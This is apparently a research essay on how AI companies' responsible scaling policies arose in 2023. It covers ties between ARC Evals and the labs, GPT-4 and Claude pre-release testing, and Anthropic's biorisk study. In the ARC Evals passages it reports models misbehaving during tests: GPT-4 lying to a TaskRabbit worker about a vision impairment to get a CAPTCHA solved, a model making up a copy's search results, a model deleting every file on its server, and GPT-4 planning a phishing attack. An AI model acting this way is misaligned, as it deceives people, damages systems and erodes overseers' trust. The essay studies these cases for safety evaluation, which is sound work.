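Amodei did not say which three months he had spent on the drafts. If they were the three before publication, the most intensive work would have begun around 19 June 2023, nearly three weeks after the extinction statement and before the White House announced its commitments. In *We're Not Ready*, dated 27 October, Karnofsky (2023) described spending much of "the last few months" on getting scaling policies adopted, which also points to the middle of the year.

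By then the government was watching Anthropic closely. One founder recalls that at a White House meeting in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the companies, in his paraphrase, "We've got our eye on you guys". Christiano also thought conditions had changed, and told Patel that he was more excited about changing policy than he would have been two years earlier. Both recollections make it plausible that political attention led Anthropic to publish its policy sooner.

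But Anthropic had already promised to publish its commitments in "the near future", and it did so six and a half months later. That pace is unsurprising for a policy that needed new tests, advice from several groups of experts and many drafts. The company might have published in September anyway, or it might have delayed the work until 2024 while it dealt with a growing business.

The strong version of the claim about insiders requires that Anthropic would have published its policy when it did even without the surge, and the evidence does not show that. The moderate version requires only that Anthropic would have published by the end of 2024, 15 months after it actually did. Its chief executive was already committed to the idea, so it probably would have met that deadline without the surge.

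## Ties between ARC Evals and the companies' safety teams

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had known each other for years when they first discussed capping scaling. In March 2017 both were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky ran. The three lived in the same house, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed these ties when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

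Amodei wanted a third party to design the scaling policy so that rivals would accept it. ARC Evals' ties to the companies' safety teams raise doubt about how independent it was. If its staff belonged to the same circle as the companies' safety staff, their agreement with Anthropic's founders is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Christiano, Barnes and Karnofsky

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. By the time Anthropic published its scaling policy, he was one of the trustees its board had to consult before changing the policy. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants in those years, and METR now lists her among its technical staff. In September 2026,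 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

Beth Barnes, who founded ARC Evals, had worked for two of the three companies and alongside the founders of the third. At DeepMind, she worked with the chief scientist, Shane Legg, on forecasting progress in deep learning. She then moved to OpenAI, where she helped set safety targets and tested code models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. She was there by 2019, so she overlapped with the people who left to found Anthropic. She told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 interview, that she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and went to ARC to work on evaluations. Her project there gradually became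 ARC Evals.

Karnofsky has the closest ties. Under the 2017 grant, he joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. He married Daniela Amodei that August and left the board in 2021, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*.

In February 2023, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would spend about three months, possibly longer, on AI safety, beginning with the standards that ARC and others were developing. He did not return to his old job, and that July he wrote in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that Berger would run the foundation alone. He left the foundation in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as Berger (2024) reported in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open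 Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Since January 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, focusing on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*.

Karnofsky has disclosed that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. When he pitched scaling policies to companies in 2023, he therefore stood to gain if two of them prospered, which gave him a reason to prefer policies that the companies could accept. His financial interest does not explain why he wanted policies at all, and his foundation had been funding work on AI risk since at least 2017.

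### Who began dangerous-capability evaluations

Anthropic's founders and former OpenAI staff give different accounts of how dangerous-capability evaluations began. In a recorded conversation among the founders, Jack Clark said other companies had "almost immediately" cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for severe dangers.

A former OpenAI employee, probably Daniel Kokotajlo, disputed this in an online discussion of the recording. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, the evaluations began at all three leading companies in the summer of 2022, and that his team at OpenAI had come up with the idea. He thought the idea came mostly from two colleagues, Barnes and Jade Leung, who were both on the team that spring.

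Another commenter, apparently Lawrence Chan, who later worked at ARC Evals, dated the proposal to April 2022. He attributed it to Leung and "Jan", presumably Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research. He also remembered that in June Barnes started what became METR. When she tried to recruit him in August, he knew of no team that was actually doing such evaluations. That doesn't fit well with a summer start at all three companies, unless the work was secret or had barely begun.

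Chan and the first commenter both recalled that the idea came up at OpenAI in the spring of 2022 and that Leung was involved. Chan was replying to the first commenter, so their accounts are not fully independent, and both men were relying on memories more than two years old. But the first commenter gave most of the credit to colleagues and asked others to correct him, which makes his account more believable than if he had claimed the idea as his own.

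Clark may also have meant a kind of team, whereas Chan and the former OpenAI employee were discussing when a kind of test began. The former employee took Clark this way, writing that no other company had anything like Anthropic's red team. Chan thought that Anthropic had been doing other red teaming before the summer, and its staff were certainly asking their models about taking over the world by March 2022. Most likely, several companies were probing their models informally, and people at OpenAI proposed making this a systematic search for catastrophic abilities. A dated OpenAI memo from April 2022 would settle the matter.

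If the proposal does date from that spring, insiders had one of the main parts of a scaling policy at least six months before ChatGPT came out, though not yet the promise to act on the results.

Barnes was on the OpenAI team that proposed the evaluations, and within months she was developing them at the nonprofit ARC. When OpenAI then began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4, it approached ARC, Barnes told Filan. One of the outside experts OpenAI invited was therefore a recent employee using an approach her old team had helped invent.

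### What ARC Evals planned in February 2023

Barnes described the plan at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much of the research on AI risk. The Bay Area conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2023, about twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release and less than two weeks before Anthropic promised its own commitments. The talk's content fits those dates, because Barnes called text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, one of the most capable available to the public, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March.

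Barnes thought a company might release a catastrophic system mainly because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the danger but expected a rival to do something just as risky. Good tests would correct the false belief. They would also help with the second problem, because companies could agree to add safeguards once a model reached a stated point, and each would know that the others had agreed too.

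ARC Evals was starting with one such point, a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Barnes showed how far text-davinci-003 was from reaching it. Her team had asked the model to improve the code that let it use a computer. The model took the sensible step of delegating a file search to a copy of itself. The search found nothing, but the copy reported some matches and made up a summary of them. On other attempts, the model deleted every file on its own server.

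When ARC Evals was designing commitments, the best public models were far from the point where those commitments would apply. Barnes based her argument on what she expected from later models, and she could have made it even without newspaper coverage of ChatGPT.

She was less sure that companies would agree. She planned to write a standard that any reasonable company ought to accept, push for it and see what happened, and she expected to know within a year or so whether it was working. Success might give safety research something like an extra year when models were very capable. She named no company that had signed up and set no date for a first policy.

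Karnofsky was more encouraging. When he announced his leave that same month, he wrote that there was "significant interest from some AI labs" in regulating themselves through safety standards. This supports the claim about insiders, because it shows that more than one company was interested before the pause letter and about five months before the White House commitments. But he didn't name the companies or give their reasons, and ChatGPT had already been out for nearly three months. His leave began on 8 March, the day Anthropic published its promise. That may be a coincidence, though he was married to Anthropic's president and well placed to know what the company was planning.

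Barnes also expected the case for standards to become easier to make. She said that a few years earlier people had dismissed researchers like her as "ridiculous sci-fi people", but that she had heard much less of this recently. She thought the trend would continue as researchers described the dangers more concretely. She attributed the change to better arguments rather than public alarm, though in February 2023 it would have been hard to tell which was responsible.

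The work on commitments had begun before the talk. Barnes told Filan that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been thinking about what companies should promise since about late 2022. They probably started a little earlier, since ARC Evals had described such promises in its job advertisement by September 2022. She said the idea of building a policy around red lines, points beyond which a company would not scale, came mostly from ARC Evals. She allowed for "some amount of independent development" at Anthropic and did not know exactly when Christiano had been talking to the company.

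### How ties can carry a policy

The ties between ARC Evals and the companies could have contributed to the scaling policies in four ways. Company staff might have got the idea from friends at ARC Evals. The companies might have let people they trusted test their models when they would have refused strangers. People could also have moved between ARC Evals and the companies, and both might have depended on funders who favored safety.

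#### Shared ideas

The strongest evidence is for shared ideas. Amodei and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, which wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with it. Christiano would not have needed to persuade Amodei that AI could cause a catastrophe before proposing a way to prevent one.

The evaluators also got ideas from the companies. Barnes told Filan that her team first considered asking companies to write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, for somebody else to review. It then worked on a common standard that matched specific safeguards to specific test results. This was difficult because the companies were so different. Google, for example, already had teams and isolated computers for protecting Gmail data, while a company such as OpenAI would have had to build something similar from scratch. A standard fair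 to all of them would have been either very complicated or much stricter than necessary.

ARC Evals therefore let each company choose its own red lines and hoped that outside pressure would tighten them over time. This allowed the three companies to publish policies that differed widely in strictness. The evaluators provided the basic design, but they included this freedom, one of its most permissive features, because of what they had learned about the companies' circumstances. They might have made the same compromise with companies they didn't know, since regulators also adjust rules after consulting the businesses that must follow them.

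#### Trust and access

ARC Evals had early access to both GPT-4 and Claude. Barnes's and Christiano's old jobs probably helped, but OpenAI was inviting dozens of outside experts at the time, so it might have invited a team with ARC Evals' skills anyway.

Access gave the evaluators experience they could use in designing policies and let them talk to several companies in confidence. According to Barnes, her team encouraged companies besides Anthropic to adopt scaling policies, gave them feedback and helped them manage the work. Few organisations could have done this without the companies' trust.

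#### Changes of job

Only the early moves between the companies and the evaluators could have helped cause the policies. Christiano and Barnes both left OpenAI before ARC Evals existed. Chris Painter, who did most of METR's policy work by 2024, had been a part-time contractor on one of Barnes's projects at OpenAI in 2019. Karnofsky joined Anthropic 16 months after it published its policy, and another Anthropic employee moved to METR after that (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

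METR's other staff mostly did not come from the companies. Barnes later estimated that only two or three of them had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. A critic replied with a list of more than a dozen who had spent years around AI safety as research fellows, students or grant-makers. Both could be right, because the critic included people whose ties to the field were not full-time technical jobs.

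Many more people have moved between the companies. In the same discussion, Barnes named about twenty people at Anthropic who had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some of them moved after 2023, but the founders had moved by 2021. Ideas about safety could therefore have passed between the companies without ARC Evals.

#### Common funders

Open Philanthropy funded both sides. Besides its grant to OpenAI, it gave ARC money for general support, according to Longterm Wiki.

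Open Philanthropy also had links to all of the early trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people. Besides Christiano, one trustee had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, and another had been managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Open Philanthropy had given more than $40 million to an organisation that a third trustee had founded, and more than $100 million to a charity that the fourth ran. Anthropic's board was therefore drawing on a fairly small network when it consulted the trustees about the scaling policy.

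None of this shows that a funder asked for a scaling policy. A general-support grant lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, and Open Philanthropy's stated aims for the OpenAI grant were broad and included encouraging alignment research and the analysis of future policy problems. Funding probably better explains why ARC could afford to work on evaluations than why companies listened.

### Access, payment and equity

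ARC Evals had very little power over the companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, posted by the end of May 2024, METR asked people not to regard its work on GPT-4 or Claude as an audit. The work had been an informal trial of what an audit might involve. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release, and METR lacked the access a proper evaluation needed.

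Barnes told Filan, "We have no power to tell them what to do," and said her team could publish research from its work with a company only if the company agreed. ARC Evals gave more freedom to the outside committee it appointed to watch for risks in its own experiments. According to ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the members could not bind ARC Evals but were free to criticise its decisions in public.

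Barnes wrote that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited staff, especially for steps that would have required little work from METR, such as reviewing a draft scaling policy or having one of its employees observe a company's testing. She thought it would be misleading to say that Anthropic was eager for outside oversight but could find nobody competent to provide it. She had an interest in winning more access, but she was also criticising a company whose policy she had helped with and whose goodwill she needed.

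In October 2026, three years after publishing its scaling policy, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Close personal ties had helped the evaluators shape the policy, but had not given them the means to check whether the company was following it.

Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had never accepted payment from the companies for evaluations, though it did receive free access to models. At that time, it accepted donations from the companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. METR no longer takes money from employees of leading AI companies, but it still uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies.

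Outsiders cannot check some of this. METR classifies information about its relations with companies, its policy work and its funding by sensitivity, and keeps some categories secret even from most of its staff, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

Barnes's shares in OpenAI are the clearest financial conflict from the period when scaling policies were taking shape. She did not sell them until 2023, partly because OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give 80 per cent of her equity to charity, but she kept a financial interest in the rest. Anthropic now thinks that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. Barnes, who founded ARC Evals, did not meet that standard when her team tested GPT-4. But the conflict is a poor explanation for her policy work, because she was asking OpenAI to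 accept restrictions that could have reduced the value of her shares.

### Whether the evaluators were a separate cause

Critics have recently drawn attention to such ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators are deeply entangled with the industry and effective altruist charities. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing safety groups too close to the top companies. In one example, METR investigated an incident at OpenAI, and a lead investigator was married to Christiano. METR replied that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation ended, and that it takes no funding from the leading companies. Others in the industry told Curi that AI research has always been a small world.

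The critics are asking whether METR can judge companies fairly, not whether ARC Evals influenced them in 2023. Close ties to a company make an evaluator less independent, but they can also help it persuade the company. An evaluator with no friends at Anthropic might never have reached its chief executive.

ARC Evals and the companies' safety staff belonged to the same network. The evaluations that the policies depend on probably began inside OpenAI, and Barnes took them to ARC. If she had stayed at OpenAI, someone there or at Anthropic might well have thought of tying development to test results. And ARC Evals could not have produced any scaling policy without people inside the companies who were willing to adopt one. Christiano and Amodei already knew each other when they agreed on such a policy, and they did not reach that conclusion independently.

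It still mattered that ARC Evals was outside the companies, because it could work with all of them. An OpenAI employee could hardly have helped Anthropic and Google DeepMind write their policies, and a company would have been suspicious of rules written by a competitor. ARC Evals probably contributed most by turning an idea that insiders already shared into something that rivals could each adopt.

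The network was in place well before the attention surge, which supports the moderate version of the claim about insiders. But it had existed for years without producing a scaling policy. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 with particular responsibility for safety, and Christiano and Barnes worked at the company for part of that time. OpenAI did not adopt a scaling policy until December 2023, three months after Anthropic did. The ties better explain how the idea could spread quickly once it existed than why companies accepted it.

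The order in which the companies published their policies fits the strength of their ties to ARC Evals. Anthropic had the closest ties and published first. Google DeepMind published last, and Barnes said in 2024 that she had been more involved with Anthropic's policy than with the others and had not read Google DeepMind's closely. This is weak evidence because there are only three companies. Anthropic also had founders who feared a catastrophe and controlled the company, so it might have published first even if none of them had met Christiano.

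## GPT-4 testing and other capability results seen inside the companies

OpenAI's staff and outside testers could use GPT-4 about seven months before the public could. Anthropic's staff had Claude for even longer before its release. If these people saw AI become much more capable in 2022 and decided that it needed limits, that could be enough to explain the scaling policies of 2023, without the attention surge.

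### GPT-4 before its release

After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before releasing it in March 2023. The company had begun some safety testing earlier, on unfinished versions of the model.

GPT-4 probably already had most of the abilities in August 2022 that the public discovered in March 2023. OpenAI later fine-tuned the model on people's ratings of its answers, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that this did not significantly change its exam results. OpenAI ran those exams on versions of the model from 16 December 2022, 23 February 2023 and 1 March 2023. These dates show when each version existed, but not when OpenAI ran the exams or who saw the results.

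The results on weapons are the closest to what scaling policies later covered. Testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. The testers could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances, and OpenAI concluded that access to the model would not be enough to produce a weapon.

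OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts to test GPT-4 probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A company that had never worried about AI copying itself probably wouldn't have asked anyone to test for it. So even if the test results led to the policies, insiders' earlier beliefs about risk had partly determined what the testers found.

At the end of its safety report on GPT-4, OpenAI listed steps it was taking and said other developers should take them too. One was to plan for sudden jumps in ability: "above a safety critical threshold, assurance of sufficient safety is required." This is nearly an if-then commitment, and OpenAI published it nine months before its Preparedness Framework. But it did not define the threshold, name a test for it or explain what would count as assurance.

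### ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and keep itself running, the ability Barnes described in her February 2023 talk. The team connected the model to a program that described a task and the available tools. GPT-4 proposed an action, the program carried it out and returned the result, and the cycle repeated. GPT-4 could run code, reason in writing before it acted, and pass parts of a task to copies of itself. When an action might have done real harm, ARC Evals simulated the result. For example, if the model sent a deceptive email, a researcher received it and replied.

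The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

OpenAI gave ARC Evals several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model for the tasks. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes said her team tried to make up for this by having people help the model. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where it indicated. Sometimes the model suggested several actions and a person chose the most promising, or a person corrected its errors to see whether it would then succeed. Even with this help,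 ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. When it planned a phishing attack, for example, it identified the steps but took them in the wrong order, sending the victim a link to a website it had not yet built.

The preliminary test did not include the final version of GPT-4, and it understated the abilities of the model OpenAI released. In the team's first public report, announced in *ARC Evals new report*, the released version completed three more of the 12 tasks than the early version did.

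Much less is known about the first tests of Claude. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) covers both Claude and GPT-4. It is dated 17 March, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first public versions of Claude, as Willison records. In the later report, systems built on the two models could complete only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals thought it unlikely that a casual user of either model could create a dangerous autonomous agent.

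ARC Evals did not present these results as the limit of what the models could do. One reader got ChatGPT to count the dogs in an image, a task the GPT-4 systems had failed, by giving it only the error messages from its own code. The team replied that better systems than its examples were almost certainly possible. The tests were too rough for a company to have safely based a decision about further training on them.

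By running the tests, the evaluators learned what a scaling policy would need. In the June interview, Barnes said that developers should scale models beyond GPT-4's capabilities in fairly small steps, with a check at each one, rather than by increasing computing power a hundredfold. She also hoped to give testers a fixed budget for improving a model, so that a company could not pass merely because nobody had tried hard enough. Three months later, Anthropic's policy contained a version of each rule. ARC Evals had advised on the policy, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. This is evidence that testing shaped the policy's contents, but not that a test result made anyone want a policy.

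### Anthropic's biological-risk study

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an outline of its research on whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company said it had spent more than 150 hours over the previous six months testing its model with leading biosecurity experts, whom it did not name. The experts used a secure version of the model without the monitoring that covers public users. They first worked out which information was dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be, because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information rather than one alarming answer.

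The model could sometimes give expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas studied. Larger models seemed more capable than smaller ones. Anthropic thought an unprotected model could speed up attackers' work and let them do things the internet alone would not, but that both effects were "likely small today". It expected a serious risk in two to three years rather than five or more. It also found that training changes and automatic filters reduced the danger.

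Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive. If the total was close to 150 hours, that is about four weeks of full-time work for one person, which is fairly little for a forecast about national security. The conclusion also suited Anthropic, because it meant the danger was real and a careful developer could control it.

Amodei had told a Senate subcommittee about the study the day before (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He warned that if progress continued and developers did not add safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

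He based his forecast on the rate of progress as well as on the test results. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and better algorithms roughly doubled what developers could get from the same chips each year. A model's power depends roughly on the product of the three, which would grow nearly sixfold a year at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and twentyfold at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). Over two years it would grow about 30-fold to 400-fold, so a model that gave slight and unreliable help in 2023 could be a reason to prepare at once.

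Amodei asked for laws requiring developers to test powerful models at regular checkpoints during training, so that they could deal with dangerous abilities before training went too far. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Anthropic published its scaling policy eight weeks later.

Testing over the next few years did not clearly show whether the forecast was right or wrong. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help with weapons-related tasks, but even the best plan a novice produced with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Still, what Amodei believed at the time matters more for explaining the 2023 policy than whether he was right.

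The policy closely matches the study. Amodei told the senators that current models showed "the first, nascent signs of risk" and that some of the necessary knowledge was not in textbooks or on Google. The policy uses nearly the same terms to separate Claude 2's safety level from the next one, so the study very likely influenced where Anthropic drew that line.

The study can explain why Anthropic's policy concentrated on biological weapons, but it is much less likely to be why Anthropic decided to have a policy. The study seems to have begun in late January 2023, six months before it was announced and about two months after ChatGPT's release. By then, Amodei and Christiano had probably already discussed a cap on scaling.

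### From test results to a policy

The argument that internal results set the date has three premises:

1. In 2022, insiders saw a jump in what AI could do.
2. The jump convinced them that they would soon need capability thresholds.
3. They therefore began to draft scaling policies.

If all three are true, the policies came out in 2023 because it took that long to write them after the 2022 results.

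#### Whether insiders saw a jump

The first premise is fairly secure for OpenAI and ARC Evals, since both worked with GPT-4 before its public release. Anthropic's founders probably did not, since OpenAI was a competitor and ARC Evals had signed agreements not to disclose what it learned. Christiano advised the ARC Evals project, so he may have known how GPT-4 was performing when he and Amodei first talked about capping scaling. Nothing public shows that he did, and he would not have been free to share it.

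Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022. It let a few outside researchers use the model that year, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. At least six months before ChatGPT came out, its founders therefore knew what a strong chatbot could do.

It is harder to say whether Claude surprised them. Amodei told the Senate that AI's progress was smooth and predictable, and that he had helped to document the trend at OpenAI in 2018. Someone who had predicted the models of 2022 would have had little reason to change his mind when they arrived. But he could still have had a reason to act then, because people may put off preparing for something they expect until it is close.

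#### Whether the jump made thresholds seem urgent

Barnes gives the best testimony for the second premise. In the June 2023 interview, she said that working through how a model might copy itself, and how far current models were from doing it, had made the danger feel "a lot less speculative to me". Current models could already do many of the basic steps. She also proposed that evaluators look closely at any model significantly more capable than GPT-4.

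However, the idea of thresholds came before the test results. ARC Evals had described thresholds in a job advertisement by September 2022, when outside testing of GPT-4 had barely begun, and the proposal for dangerous-capability evaluations apparently dates from the spring of that year. The test results could have made thresholds seem more urgent, but they probably didn't inspire them. OpenAI's staff might have got the idea from unfinished versions of GPT-4, which the company was already testing, though nobody has said so publicly.

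ARC Evals was also hesitant after it had tested GPT-4. On an early version of its website, written after ChatGPT came out, it said it was not sure whether it would establish safety standards and was exploring the idea "preliminarily". This does not read as if the test results had just convinced the team that companies needed standards immediately, though a small team may have been avoiding promises it could not keep.

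People who treat these mostly reassuring findings as a reason for alarm usually argue that the trend matters more than the current level. A town is safe today if the river is two metres below the top of its flood wall, but if the river has risen a metre since yesterday, the town should decide now at what height people will leave. An if-then commitment is most useful before the danger arrives, because the company can still write it calmly.

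This reply works better for Anthropic's biology study, which compared larger and smaller models, than for ARC Evals' test of GPT-4. ARC Evals could see that GPT-4 did better than older models, but it lacked a consistent series of measurements. It was changing its methods during the testing and had not tested the final version.

#### Whether insiders began drafting because of it

The third premise is the weakest. Amodei dates the first conversation about a cap to late 2022, which fits the premise, but in his published account he does not mention a test result that prompted it. Seeing a powerful model early also did not reliably lead to a scaling policy. OpenAI had the best evidence about GPT-4 but published its policy three months after Anthropic did. Microsoft's Bing and safety teams worked with OpenAI on deploying GPT-4 safely, but Microsoft published no scaling policy in 2023.

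OpenAI's leaders had seen GPT-4 and thought about its dangers, but they responded with a careful release rather than a rule about when to stop training. The company was concerned that GPT-4 would set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards, so it asked forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March anyway, because it judged that it had balanced the risks against the benefits of use and the chance to learn from it.

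The first scaling policy came 13 months after GPT-4's training ended. This delay is only weak evidence against capability results having prompted Anthropic's policy, since the company had announced its plan by March 2023. It is stronger evidence in the case of OpenAI, which made no comparable announcement that spring.

Internal results may have prompted leaders who already wanted limits on scaling, such as Anthropic's, to act sooner. They do not seem to have persuaded leaders who had other plans.

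### The overlap with public attention

The public could see AI's progress soon after insiders did. OpenAI released ChatGPT three to four months after it finished training GPT-4. Progress in AI led to both the testers' findings and the alarm in the press, and these came so close together that the timing of the policies is consistent with either as the cause.

The gap between the GPT-4 results and ChatGPT's release was so short that the lack of a policy in that period is uninformative. If a company needs at least six months to get from a worrying result to a published policy, no policy based on the GPT-4 results could have appeared before ChatGPT did on 30 November 2022. We would almost certainly find no policy by that date, whether or not those results caused the later policies. The gap for Claude was six months or more, so the lack of a published policy from Anthropic in 2022 counts slightly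 against the idea that its own model had alarmed its founders into action.

Some of the surge in concern that might have pushed companies towards scaling policies began with tests inside those companies. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed American officials on its biology study, and that all of them had found the results disquieting. After the hearing, Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* led with the danger he had described. ARC Evals noted that its story about the TaskRabbit worker had received more attention than it expected.

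The influence probably also ran the other way, from governments to the companies' testing. Anthropic said that its biology study took place in the first half of 2023, when officials were becoming interested in this kind of danger, and it joined the White House commitments to test for biological risks five days before it published the results. Anthropic later called it striking that every leading company's safety framework mentions biological risk, since general-purpose language models are not built for biology. The companies may all have seen similar test results, or they may have been responding to the same governments.

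The overlap weakens the moderate version of the claim about insiders less than the strong one. Without the surge in public attention, OpenAI would still have tested GPT-4, and Anthropic could still have hired biosecurity experts. By mid-2023, Anthropic's leaders could have had much the same evidence that models might be dangerous within three years, and they would have had another year and a half to publish a threshold. The strong version needs proof that internal results, rather than public attention, determined when the policies were published, and that would require records from the tests.

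| Record | If test results set the date | If public attention set the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first contact with the biosecurity experts | Before 30 November 2022 | After ChatGPT's success, or after a request from officials |
| ARC Evals' private messages to OpenAI about GPT-4 | A call in 2022 for limits on the next model | Results alone, with talk of limits only from the spring of 2023 |
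| Notes from Amodei and Christiano's first conversation about a cap | Discussion of what Claude or GPT-4 could do | Discussion of the reaction to ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's test logs, set beside its drafts | New thresholds soon after new results | New thresholds soon after meetings with officials |

The date of first contact with the experts should be the easiest to establish, since they presumably signed contracts before getting access to an unprotected model. A contract from autumn 2022 would show that Anthropic was worried enough to pay for the study before the public took an interest. One from January 2023 would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have signed it after months of planning or after just noticing the headlines.

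## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to their frameworks

Dario Amodei has said he drafted Anthropic's policy himself. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the public record consists mostly of announcements, credits and a few talks. It shows that safety staff at both companies had worked on parts of a scaling policy before Anthropic published one, but it contains much less evidence about why their leaders agreed to publish.

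### OpenAI before Anthropic's policy

OpenAI had a rule based on a capability threshold before any company had a scaling policy. A Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft had to approve any model above the threshold before either company released it. GPT-4 was the first such model. OpenAI (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, a document for the British summit, that this arrangement had some features of a responsible scaling policy and that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform its new framework.

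This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's leaders would accept some check on releases without a rival's example. But crossing the threshold led only to a review and required no particular safeguard, and the board had no say over training. OpenAI did not tell the summit where the threshold was. It also had a reason to stress the resemblance, since governments were about to compare the companies' policies.

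Some of OpenAI's policy staff were also writing about safety standards for the whole industry. Jade Leung, whom former colleagues credit with helping to propose dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022, was among the OpenAI employees who helped write *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). The paper proposed that developers assess a model's risks before releasing it and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. So the idea of basing release decisions on risk assessments was familiar inside OpenAI that summer, at least among policy staff.

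Superalignment, OpenAI's best-known safety team, probably had a smaller part in the framework. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, using 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. The team was researching how to control AI much smarter than people, while the framework was mainly about measuring whether a model could help someone do serious damage. The framework lists Superalignment as one of several teams to consult.

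OpenAI's promise of computing power shows that safety staff could win expensive commitments from the company's leaders two months before Anthropic published its policy. But it was a promise to spend, so OpenAI could have kept it while training ever larger models.

### The Preparedness team

On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was building a team called Preparedness under Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" covering tests, protective measures and oversight. OpenAI presented the news alongside its contributions to the British summit and referred to the promises it made at the White House in July.

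The company soon renamed the policy the Preparedness Framework. A surviving copy of the summit document uses the new name, but quotations from that autumn use the old one. In both versions, OpenAI explained that it was not calling its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale. But an OpenAI employee advertising the team's jobs on a forum called the planned document "our version of an RSP". This shows that OpenAI had the idea of an RSP in mind by late October.

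It is hard to tell whether OpenAI began work on its framework before 19 September, when Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI's October announcement already named the four kinds of risk that the final framework tracks, and finding someone to lead the team and agreeing on its job could easily have taken more than five weeks. ARC Evals had also been discussing such policies with companies in private, so OpenAI could have started from its advice without waiting for Anthropic. But no public document from before 19 September mentions a plan for OpenAI's framework, whereas Anthropic had announced its own plan in March.

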